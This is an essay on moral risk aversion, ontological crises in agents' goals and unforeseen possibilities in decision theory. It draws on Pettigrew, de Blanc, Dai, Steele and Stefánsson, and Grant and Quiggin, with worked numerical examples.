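A different benchmark can reverse the advice. If the government owes its citizens 20 more than they have now, doing nothing leaves a certain shortfall of 20, which counts as −40. Acting carries a 0.4 chance of a shortfall of 40, which counts as −32, so the government should act. The advice therefore depends on the choice of benchmark, which needs to be justified even when it is the status quo. *Better difference-making views* criticises a related kind of risk aversion, which compares an act with a default option, for favouring the default without good reason. Almost anything people do might backfire, so this attitude could lead them to do very little.

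There is little survey evidence that most people regard caution as a duty. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, asked some people to choose between saving 45 of 50 stranded people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving all 50, and asked others to choose between saving 5 for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving all 50. Across both versions, the least common answer was that the safe rescue was morally required. The evidence is weak because only 98 usable responses remained after an attention check and the differences between answers were not statistically significant.

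### The argument from repeated choices

People who refuse a single gamble usually still want a long series of them. With r(p) = p², someone would refuse up to seven independent copies of the basic act but accept a package of eight or more. Ten copies have a total score of about 5.5, and a hundred have a total of about 290, because good and bad results increasingly cancel out. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the typical variation around it grows only with the square root of that number.

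Zhao uses this to argue that we should nearly always maximise expected moral value. The decisions needn't be identical. If they are independent and none is far larger than the rest, everyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher expected value. Someone who chooses the safe option each time ends up with a series of choices that they consider worse. Zhao concludes that they should choose the best policy for the whole series and stick to it, even when they would prefer the safe option in a decision considered alone. Wilkinson (2022) describes the challenge that such arguments pose to risk-averse theories: if they lead to nearly the same choices in practice as the simpler, risk-neutral theory, we might as well adopt that one.

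The argument works well for a foundation that makes hundreds of grants, but much less well for the acts that most call for caution. Zhao accepts that it fails when the stakes of one decision outweigh those of all the others. A dam across the North Sea would outweigh all of any planner's other decisions, even if those included many harbour walls. The argument also assumes that people can take the next gamble after a loss, but bankruptcy or extinction would leave them with no later gains to make up for it.

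### When doing nothing is also a gamble

So far, doing nothing has been the safe option, but risk aversion can favour an irreversible act when that act removes the uncertainty. Suppose a village lies below a lake held back by a natural dam of loose rock. If the dam holds, which has a probability of 0.6, the lake will bring the village benefits worth 20. If it bursts, the flood will do harm of 20. The villagers can drain the lake permanently, which leaves them with 0 for certain. Leaving the lake alone has an expected value of 4, so it is better than draining by that measure. With r(p) = p², however, leaving it alone scores −5.6, so risk-averse villagers should drain it.

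In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) takes this reasoning to its extreme. He assumes that the value of the future is its total happiness minus its total suffering. In his model, a very long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in 100,000, while an equally long miserable one is worth −10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in ten million. Most of the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth 10¹¹, and extinction within a century has a value close to zero by comparison. Expected value strongly favours survival, because the happy future adds 10¹⁴ and the miserable one subtracts only 10¹².

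Risk aversion reverses this. With r(p) = p², the weight of the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion, while the weight of the miserable one doubles. The happy future then adds only 10⁹ and the miserable one subtracts 2 × 10¹², far more than the middling future can offset. Making extinction more likely therefore raises the score. Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude, and expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

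One of those assumptions is that a utilitarian should be risk-averse when choosing. Pettigrew argues that a theory of which outcomes are good does not settle how to choose between uncertain prospects. He suggests that people might use their own attitude to risk, or one that reflects the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. In a later defence, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), he points out that most people are risk-averse now and probably will be in future. Andreas Mogensen had objected that Buchak's reasons for deferring to other people's attitudes fit badly with total utilitarianism. Someone who cares only about the sum of welfare can take account of any distress a risk causes, but needn't adopt other people's attitudes to it. This objection seems right, though it doesn't help a utilitarian who is personally risk-averse.

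Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply also applies here. Even someone desperate to avoid a miserable future should prefer to make a good one more likely instead, for example by working to prevent permanent totalitarianism. The realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war, would also cause great suffering and could make a miserable future more likely.

They also found that Buchak's theory can count against waiting. In a deliberately unrealistic example, all civilisations have a 70% chance of becoming utopias, worth 100 per planet, and a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100. An empty planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so a risk-averse agent would rather end civilisation here. The agent can do so now, or wait for a technology with an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on a second planet too. Acting now scores −2, because the second planet's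 gamble remains. Waiting scores −15.5, although it only adds an option the agent would want to use. The added chance of a middling outcome, worth 0, reduces the weight of the best outcome from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight of the worst only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

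## When the concepts that define a goal stop fitting the world

The examples so far have assumed that the people deciding can recognise a gain or a loss. But people state their goals in terms of particular objects and properties, and they may later discover that these don't exist or are less clear-cut than they seemed. The set of objects and properties an agent uses to describe the world is its ontology. An agent that has to give up the ontology in which it stated its goals faces an ontological crisis.

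Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the example of a machine that models the world using only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace its physics with quantum mechanics, the new model may not include atoms, leaving the machine unable to determine which states are good.

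An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensations, which it will always have. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine want it to change the world, not just its own readings. Another approach is to give the agent a description and let it search its model of the world for a match. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) acknowledges that there may be no match, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

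### Translating a goal

De Blanc's method translates a goal from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. The goal is a utility function U, which gives each state in O₀ a number for how good it is. The method looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀. The translated utility function, U∘φ, converts a new state into old terms and applies U to the result. The map is stochastic, so it can spread one new state over several old ones. If φ treats a new state as 30% an old state worth 10 and 70% an old state worth 20, the new state is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17.

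To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the opposite direction, here called ψ. Each model contains a set of states, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. With good maps, either model can simulate the other. For example, φ converts a state in the new model into the old model's states, the old model predicts what an action will do, and ψ converts the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict the same observations.

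De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P gives the true probabilities and Q the approximate ones, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree, and it grows as Q gives lower probabilities to things that often happen. For example, if a coin is fair but someone believes it lands heads three times in four, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. The method adds up the divergences for all states, actions and observations, and chooses φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.

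De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map that de Blanc's program found was:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
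| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other place 0, which is what most people would expect. The middle place causes no trouble because the goal doesn't depend on it. If the goal had instead been to stand in the third of the four places, the translation would give the fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent already knows everything about the corridor, so it can't learn anything that would turn the 0.5 into 0 or 1, as it might if the 0.5 were a probability.

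Even the original goal has another possible reading. In a corridor of four places, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" mean the same place. In a corridor of five they don't, and de Blanc allowed that someone might conceivably prefer the second. The first reading is correct if the programmers wanted the agent next to the far door, and the second is correct if they wanted it under a lamp three steps from the near door. The method yields the first because the agent can see when it is at an end, and doors or lamps that the model leaves out don't affect the result.

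De Blanc acknowledged the method's limits. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. The program improved its maps in small steps from random starting points and often got stuck on inferior answers. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same senses and possible actions. Converting a state to the other ontology and back loses some information. De Blanc noted that this nearly recovers the original state, but the middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise usually as one of its neighbours.

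### The model that people use every day

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2012 that people face the same problem. Dai imagined a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its goal refers to coins. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model, and the robot crashes.

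People's everyday model of the world contains themselves, other people and inanimate matter. Pain is a property of a person in this model, but physics describes no such property. Dai thought that people had never translated their values into physics. They keep the everyday model and use physics for particular tasks, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai doubted that this would still work if people could copy or merge their minds. If someone made a thousand copies of themselves before an election, anyone who believed in one vote per person would have to decide what a person is.

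The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, calls a believer's loss of faith in God a clear example of an ontological crisis. Dai doubted that it was severe, or even a crisis. An ontology of people and matter is just an ontology of gods, people and matter with the number of gods set to zero. But the size of the change is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes. Someone whose only goal is to do what God wants has no goal left after losing faith, while someone who learns that apples are made of atoms can go on eating them.

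Dai's deeper worry was that there might be no good translation. Many people dislike the idea that their morality is arbitrary, so they would want a principled reason for choosing one translation over another. But evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to convert it. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai added that people's values seem only partly defined even within the everyday model. For example, Dai had no answer when comparing outcomes involving unimaginably large numbers of people.

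The researcher Stuart Armstrong asks for less than Dai does. His *Generalised models* is about moving from one imperfect model to the next, which he calls "model splintering" when the old concepts break down. On this approach, people only have to deal with the ambiguities they actually meet, and don't need a translation that works in every possible universe.

### When several translations fit

Often an old concept has more than one possible translation into the new theory. In Newton's physics, an object has a single mass, whatever its speed. In relativity, it has a proper mass, which stays the same, and a relativistic mass, which grows as it speeds up. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hartry Field's view, from *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), that Newtonians partly referred to both, and that there is no fact about which one they meant. Others reply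 that relativity gives reason to prefer proper mass, since it is the same for every observer.

An object's proper mass and relativistic mass are almost equal at ordinary speeds, but at 60% of the speed of light, an object with a proper mass of 100 kg has a relativistic mass of 125 kg. A rule against cargo with a mass of more than 110 kg would allow this object if "mass" meant proper mass and forbid it if "mass" meant relativistic mass. Nobody applying the rule on Earth could have noticed the difference.

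Goals can split in the same way. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The people who built it knew about atoms but not what is inside them. Diamond is made of carbon, so once the machine learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. More chemistry won't help, because the machine already knows how the two differ. People face a similar question about chimpanzees. They are used to caring about whole human minds, and when they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about an animal that has only some of those parts. Translating a goal into new concepts therefore partly involves deciding what to value.

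In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong explained that there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept and sometimes several. A change of ontology is one end of a continuum that also includes very small changes. The standard examples may make the problem look easier than it is. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers on the subject usually choose cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

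### From rival translations to caution

Suppose a conservation agency wants to preserve a rare toad that lives in two ponds. By draining the northern pond and enlarging the southern one, it could raise the number of toads from 1,000 to 1,500. A few years later, biologists discover that the northern toads are a separate species that looks the same. The agency's goal can now be translated as having as many toads as possible of either kind, or as keeping both species in existence. Both translations fit the agency's earlier decisions, which affected the two ponds alike, but only the first supports draining the northern pond. If the agency has already drained it, it has acted on the first translation without knowing that the second was possible.

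Cases like this support a general argument for caution. People state their goals in concepts that they may have to revise. After a revision, there may be several ways to restate a goal in the new concepts that fit past practice equally well but have different implications for whether to take a particular action. If the action is irreversible, anyone who takes it before the revision decides the question before those restatements can be considered.

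The argument doesn't assume that revisions usually count against acting. Suppose the plan is worth 20 on the agency's present understanding, and there is a 10% chance that biologists will revise the concept within ten years. The revision is equally likely to make the plan worth 120 or −80. (It would be worth more if the northern toads proved to be an invasive species, for instance.) The average is still 20, so acting now is worth 20. If the agency waits ten years, at a cost of 2 if it then goes ahead, waiting is worth

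0.9 × 18 + 0.05 × 118 + 0.05 × 0 = 22.1

so the agency should wait. If the chance of a revision is only 2%, waiting is worth about 18.8 and the agency should go ahead.

This is the argument from expected learning again, except that the agency learns what its goal should mean. It becomes a separate reason for caution when the agency can't produce these numbers. The staff might estimate how often biologists split a species in two, but they could hardly list every way the concept of a toad might fail, or work out what each failure would imply for the ponds, and they don't need the list if they keep both ponds.

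However, some revision nobody has thought of could count against any act, including leaving the ponds alone. The argument favours caution only if one option clearly leaves more of the possible translations achievable. It also gives little reason for caution once a revision has happened and the translations agree. Armstrong proposed that when the natural ways of extending a machine's goals disagree, the machine should become more conservative and ask people for guidance. By the same rule, the agency could go ahead with any plan that is good for both species.

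### Concepts that survive a change of theory

People have less reason to avoid irreversible actions if the concepts that define their goals usually survive a change of theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people can keep their values through radical changes in physics because they never defined those values in terms of physics.

Philosophers of science have also found that old theories often carry over into new ones. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, discusses a theorem that, under natural conditions, the parts of a theory that made it successful correspond to something in a later theory that succeeds in the same domain. Schurz applies this even to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes keeping an old term if one can specify what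 it refers to within the range where the old theory is accurate. Both ideas are reassuring about that range, but an irreversible act on a new scale can take people outside it, as with the cargo at 60% of the speed of light.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a translation is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each uses some hidden quantity that fully explains how the parts are related. Alice can be sure that her quantity is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, if and only if she could also work hers out from either part alone. Temperature meets this condition because any two well-separated samples of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and once someone knows it, the details of one sample don't help them predict the other.

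The result follows because Bob's quantity explains the whole connection between the two parts, so it must contain any information that Alice could get from either part alone. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use one entire part as his hidden quantity, and Alice's would then have to be a function of that part. Wentworth and Lorell showed that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. They also cited evidence that different minds tend to form similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that a word might mean.

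This means the goal of de Blanc's temperature-keeping machine would probably survive the move to quantum physics. It is less helpful with people's deeper goals, because quantities that pass the test don't always exist, and it is hard to tell whether "person" or "pain" would pass. A concept can also survive without settling what to do. After the biologists' discovery, "toad" still means an animal of either species, but the agency has to decide whether that is what it wants to preserve.

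### Rescuing what people value

Some people reply to Dai that human values already refer to the real world. The world produces people's concepts by some process, and people's values apply to those concepts, so the process and the values together amount to a set of values about the world itself, whatever it consists of. This works as long as people are content with how the process sorts things. The agency's staff may now want to correct the way it grouped the two species of toad, which they couldn't tell apart by eye.

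In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the related argument that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value that other thing in the same way. His example is a species that values warmth in the outside world for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and some of the species despair because they think the universe contains no real heat. Yudkowsky replies that the moving particles are heat, so heat does exist. Those who despair are making a value judgement that heat is worth having only if it isn't made of anything else.

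Yudkowsky accepts that consistency alone can't settle the matter. A creature that had stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would one that cared about moving particles. He is appealing to people who are still confused and would rather not end up valuing nothing. This seems a good answer to despair, because someone who reads that happiness is just neurons firing learns something about how happiness works but gets no new reason to stop wanting it.

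This approach is a weaker answer to the problem of rival translations. Yudkowsky notes that if the species had treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of fireplaces as a single valuable warmth, it would have to decide which of the two to keep valuing. Theories that rest on factual mistakes raise a further choice. Someone who believed that goodness was whatever God wanted, and then lost their faith, could look for the nearest thing to a god or start again from the feelings that had led them to the theory.

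Yudkowsky finds starting again more appealing in that case, but he leaves open how much of their moral thinking people should rebuild this way. Christian theology helped bring about opposition to slavery, so people who discarded every moral belief with a mistaken origin could lose some of their best ones. People who follow his principle would look for a translation, but they often couldn't use the principle to choose between translations. If they act irreversibly on the first one they find, they may discover a better one when it is too late to use it.

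### Acting in the middle of a crisis

The 2020 essay *Adding Up To Normality* compares someone whose basic beliefs change to an aeroplane passenger who learns that their understanding of lift is wrong. The plane doesn't fall, because whatever was keeping it up still is. The writer had left a religion and was terrified of becoming a nihilist, so they promised not to change every moral rule at once, and to change a rule only after deciding, on sober reflection, that it was wrong.

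The title comes from a line by the novelist Greg Egan, "It all adds up to normality." LessWrong's entry on the phrase treats it mainly as the principle that a new scientific theory must still account for what people have already observed. The principle is weaker when extended to ethics, because two theories can predict the same observations and still have different moral implications.

If new theories leave ordinary conduct mostly intact, people have less reason to worry about relying on their present concepts for routine acts. But the essay also advises caution about drastic ones. In a discussion with readers, the writer explained that people in a crisis of faith are "prone to flailing around" and do things they would have reconsidered after a week or a month of thought. Unless there is an emergency, they should take few irreversible actions in the meantime.

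People may be prone to this because their old restraints disappear before they have found new ones. A rule that rested on a false belief may also have other support, but finding it takes time. Someone who ranked God's wishes above everything else may never have worked out how other goods compare, so if they stop believing, they must suddenly rely on preferences they have hardly used. Feelings can also be slow to adjust. Arbital's entry on ontology identification explains that people's desires respond to their built-in picture of other people and don't automatically carry over to a picture of people as atoms. Harm described in the new terms may therefore seem not to matter.

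People may also translate one of their values and lose the others. In a later post, Dai discusses people who decide to judge acts more by their consequences, and who assume that the part of them that does this already holds all their real values. They can then lose values they used to express through rules or social roles. A person who loves animals might translate this love into a wish to reduce suffering, and conclude that it would be best if wild animals died out. This conclusion leaves out everything else the person loved about animals, and if they acted on it, nobody could correct the omission. The evidence that people lose values this way is anecdotal, and much of it comes from people describing their own crises.

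Readers of the essay objected that carrying on as normal isn't always safe. If the pilot of the world's first plane realises that they don't understand lift, they should land as soon as possible. If a wildlife protection activist hears that most wild animals may live short and horrible lives, they could be doing harm by continuing. The writer added that if the plane shows signs of falling, people should first get to a safer state that gives them time to think. For the activist, that might mean taking a holiday, which is easier to reverse than resigning. Another reader pointed out that a crisis is sometimes the only time people manage to change long-standing habits, so waiting until it has passed may mean never changing them.

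### Ontological longtermism

Longtermists believe that the effects of present acts on the distant future matter a great deal morally. In *The Case for Ontological Longtermism* (EA Forum, 2025), James Yamada argued that they should give high priority to improving humanity's ontology, its concepts of what exists, as a goal in its own right. Medieval Christians who wanted to do the most good might have tried to save souls by spreading their religion, perhaps by force. In Yamada's view, their choice could have been reasonable given their beliefs, but it was directed at things that don't exist.

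Yamada compares doing good to walking north with a faulty compass. If the compass is off by an angle Θ, the traveller's progress north is the distance walked times cos Θ. An error of 60° halves that progress, and with an error of more than 90°, walking further takes the traveller further south. Yamada concludes that correcting the compass is worth more when the error is large. Reducing the error from 30° to 20° raises cos Θ from 0.87 to 0.94, while reducing it from 80° to 70° raises cos Θ from 0.17 to 0.34.

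This pattern reverses beyond 90°. For a traveller heading due south, a correction of 10° raises cos Θ only from −1 to −0.98. More seriously, Yamada has no way to estimate Θ and admits that nobody can put reasonable bounds on it. The main evidence that it is large comes from history, but some of the examples are about means rather than ends. Germ theory, as Yamada accepts, mainly helped people to protect health, which they already valued. The comparison also assumes that there is one correct direction, north, but if several translations of a goal fit equally well, there may be no single direction from which to measure the error.

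It is also unclear whether research into ontology would do more good than harm. One reader objected that people could wrongly conclude from it that they had found out what matters, and do lasting damage as a result. Yamada conceded there was no strong case that discovery is good overall, but still saw value in more local aims such as cooperating and preserving options.

The strongest part of the proposal is its warning against ontological lock-in, where institutions make one set of concepts permanent. People can act on this warning without estimating Θ. For example, the conservation agency could require biologists to check what it means by "toad" before anyone drains a pond.

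## Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The conservation agency could not list every way its concept of a toad might fail. People can overlook ordinary facts in the same way. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth might eat the cactus, or that it might not and the effort would be wasted. It never occurs to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it eradicated the cactus, but some of the other species they introduced to control pests were less successful.

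Overlooking a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. Someone who gives zero probability to the moth eating native plants is certain that it won't, and Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that such a person would bet everything they own on it. Someone who has never considered the question has no view either way, and so no reason to take the bet. Steele and Stefánsson count people as unaware of a possibility if they couldn't take it into account without more evidence or further thought. This includes early industrialists, who had no idea that their factories could warm the planet, and people who momentarily forget something they know.

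To calculate an expected value, people list the possible outcomes and divide all the probability among them. The calculation includes a disaster on the list even if it is unlikely, but leaves out any disaster that nobody has thought of, however bad it would be.

### A column for the unknown

People often suspect they have missed something without knowing what. Steele and Stefánsson represent this by adding a catch-all column to the decision table for whatever the person may have left out. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried the technique on the scale needed to combat climate change. People could stop adding particles, but might be unable to undo any damage already done.

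Suppose a policy-maker fills in the table as follows. Each figure is the difference the particles would make, so it already accounts for any surprises that warming would bring without them.

| | Works as planned | Works, but causes severe smog | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Use the particles | 30 | 10 | −300 |
| Don't use them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both of the cases she can describe, using the particles is better. But their expected value is

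0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −9

so she refuses, even if she isn't averse to risk.

Steele and Stefánsson reply that she can base the −300 on experience rather than inventing it, since the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society. They also think this kind of reasoning is more ordinary than it seems. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without distinguishing a collision from an attack by magpies.

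The catch-all stands only for possibilities the policy-maker suspects she has missed, because nobody could grasp every other way the world might be. If she has no such suspicion, she has no extra column. The catch-all also excludes any unimagined forms of a possibility she has already listed, such as severe smog, because these belong in the column she already has for it.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on a number that has little support. If the policy-maker had written −200 instead of −300, the expected value would be 1 and she would go ahead. With a bad enough number in the last column, anyone could justify refusing any action. Steele and Stefánsson show how to infer her expectations from her choice. If she prefers the particles in every listed case and still refuses, she must expect the unlisted cases to be bad enough to outweigh the rest. This inference doesn't show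 whether she is right to expect that.

### What a discovery does to older beliefs

The policy-maker's task would be easier if discovering a new possibility left her other beliefs undisturbed. Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, have a standard rule for learning which of the possibilities they have considered is true. It doesn't cover the discovery of a new one. For that, the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two possibilities that can't both be true, and P and P₊ are a person's probabilities before and after the discovery, the rule is

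P(A)/P(B) = P₊(A)/P₊(B)

For example, suppose a tenant thinks there is a 60% chance that the rent will go up next year and a 40% chance that it won't. He then realises that the landlord might sell the flat, and gives this a probability of 20%. Under the rule, the other two probabilities fall to 48% and 32%, so a higher rent is still one and a half times as likely as no increase.

This seems right for the tenant because the possibility of a sale gives him no evidence about whether the rent would rise or fall. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Before Einstein, physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but none of them had considered the special theory of relativity. Once they learned of the theory and accepted it, they became much more confident that the speed is the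 same for every observer.

In their other example, a man's partner says that she has to work late, and that evening he sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he hadn't considered. If he thought an affair four times as likely as friendship before, he may now think it less likely than friendship. It would be unreasonable to keep the old ratio, because he arrived at it only by failing to think of an innocent explanation.

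Defenders of the rule can divide such cases into two steps, in which the man first adds the party to his list, leaving the old ratio unchanged, and then learns something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because the man receives no further evidence that could explain the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also describes two steps, but in his version people first revise the set of possibilities they recognise and then extend their beliefs to the new set. He was responding to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, whose *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results.

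Schipper adds that it isn't clear why people should stick to their old ratios after finding that the list of possibilities behind them was incomplete. He still expects the rule to be useful in economic models, and it holds whenever the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. But nobody can check whether a possibility is irrelevant before knowing what it is. The policy-maker might discover an atmospheric process that adds a new danger and also makes severe smog much more likely than she had thought.

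This doesn't by itself give her a reason to refuse. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people who expect only to become more aware should already hold the beliefs they expect, on average, to hold afterwards. If the policy-maker expects that she will come to think smog more likely, she should think it more likely now. If she has no idea which way her beliefs will move, she has a reason to wait, provided waiting would teach her something. To refuse outright, she needs some reason to think what she has missed is mostly bad.

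### A rule for people who know they are missing something

In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) doubt that people can assign a probability to having missed something. They had already found that, in the standard logical models of belief, nobody can believe that there is a possibility they are unaware of. But someone who has repeatedly discovered such possibilities can infer from experience that there are probably more. They think this inference doesn't provide a probability. They propose a rule that limits which plans a person may consider, and the person then chooses the remaining plan with the highest expected value.

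In their model, someone has to approve or reject a project that brings a benefit of 10 and has a 50% chance of doing damage. The damage is 8 if the hazard is of a familiar kind, but there is a 30% chance that it is of another kind, which does damage of 80. A study costing 1 would show which kind of hazard the project has, but the person deciding has never thought of the second kind.

She expects approval to bring 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. She expects only 5 if she does the study first, because as far as she can see it couldn't change her decision. She therefore approves the project at once. An observer who knew about both hazards would calculate that this is worth

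0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (10 − 0.5 × 80) = −4.8

Rejecting the project is worth 0. The best plan is to do the study and reject the project if the hazard is severe, which is worth

0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2

The study therefore improves on immediate approval by 8, but to the chooser it appears to have no value. The case for waiting to learn depended on people being able to estimate what they might find out. Here, the chooser discovers the severe hazard only when the damage occurs, too late to reject the project.

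Grant and Quiggin offer two versions of a precautionary principle. Both require a secure option, one whose results no surprise can affect. Here, that option is rejecting the project. Without a secure option, the principle might rule out everything, as its critics complain. Under the strong version, the chooser excludes any plan that experience suggests is open to bad surprises, so she rejects the project and gets 0. She can't even do the study, because it might reveal a severe hazard and leave her 1 worse off than if she had done nothing.

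Grant and Quiggin thought it perverse for a principle of caution to forbid people from investigating. Their modified principle allows a plan that is open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback that limits the loss to a known amount, smaller than what the plan would gain if there were no surprise. Studying first meets this condition because it gains 5 if there is no severe hazard and loses 1 if there is.

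### When each version does better

The chooser can't calculate how well these rules will serve her, because she doesn't know which possibilities she has missed. Grant and Quiggin compare following such a rule to taking advice from someone better informed. For any probability h that the hazard is severe, that adviser could calculate that approving at once is worth 6 − 36h and studying first is worth 5 − 6h.

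| Chance that the hazard is severe | Approve at once | Study first | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.28 | 4.88 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 30% | −4.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 90% | −26.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The strong version does better than ignoring the problem if approving at once is really worth less than nothing, which here means that h is above one in six. Grant and Quiggin proved that the modified version does better than the strong one whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not, because the fallback loses less than the plan would otherwise gain. With these figures, the modified version does better until h reaches five in six. Ignoring the problem is best only if h is below one in thirty, when the study isn't worth its cost.

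These results depend on the study finding the hazard. If it misses half of the severe hazards and the chooser approves those projects by mistake, studying first is worth 3.2 − 4.5 = −1.3, and she would do better to reject the project without a study. Studies could well miss hazards this way, because people usually design them to look for the kinds of harm they already know about. Any safeguard against an irreversible act has to be in place before the act, so the choice depends on what people can find out beforehand.

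The modified version also helps when the person who proposes a project isn't the one who suffers the damage. Suppose a company receives the benefit of 10 and pays for the study, while the public bears any harm. If the regulator approves projects without a study, the company gets 10 without doing one and has no reason to look for hazards. If the regulator rejects every project without a study, a company that knows the odds can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from doing one, compared with 0 otherwise. The combined result for the company and the public then rises from −4.8 to 3.2. This fits the 1998 Wingspread statement, a well-known version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

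### Whether surprises are mostly bad

The model contains only bad surprises, but real projects can also turn out unexpectedly well. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson point out that those who chose hydropower didn't know one of the best reasons for it, which is that it warms the climate much less than coal does.

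Suppose the 30% chance of a surprise includes both good and bad surprises. A bad surprise makes the project worth −30, as before, and an equally large good one makes it worth 42 instead of the usual 6. If half of all surprises are bad, approving the project at once is worth 6 on average, which is what the unaware chooser expected. Rejecting it is better only if more than about 78% of surprises are bad.

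Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, accept that the presumption against surprises isn't general. They give scientific research as an example where surprises tend to be good, and apply the presumption to activities with poorly understood risks to health or the environment. In these "domains of unfavourable surprises", their formal theory ranks any act that could have an unforeseen bad consequence below the worst outcome the person has foreseen. Someone who followed it would accept that worst outcome for certain to avoid even a small chance of an unforeseen bad consequence, which is hard to defend unless that consequence could be catastrophic.

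The best evidence that surprises are mostly bad comes from large construction projects. In the 1960s, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners benefit from not knowing what difficulties lie ahead, because they also underestimate their ability to solve them. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo it depended on flowered and died, but the managers found other supplies and the mill survived. Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested the idea on a larger set of projects and found the opposite pattern. The average project cost substantially more and brought substantially smaller benefits than planned. Flyvbjerg concluded that Hirschman went wrong partly because he chose projects according to how they turned out.

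This supports caution about large projects, but not every overrun is a surprise. When a transit terminal in San Francisco went about $300 million over budget, the former mayor Willie Brown wrote that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". If officials knowingly underestimate costs, the overruns are evidence of their motives more than of possibilities that nobody considered. Someone who defends caution by listing technologies that went wrong also repeats Hirschman's mistake of choosing cases by their outcome. And people see surprises only from projects that went ahead, so they never learn which good surprises they missed by refusing others.

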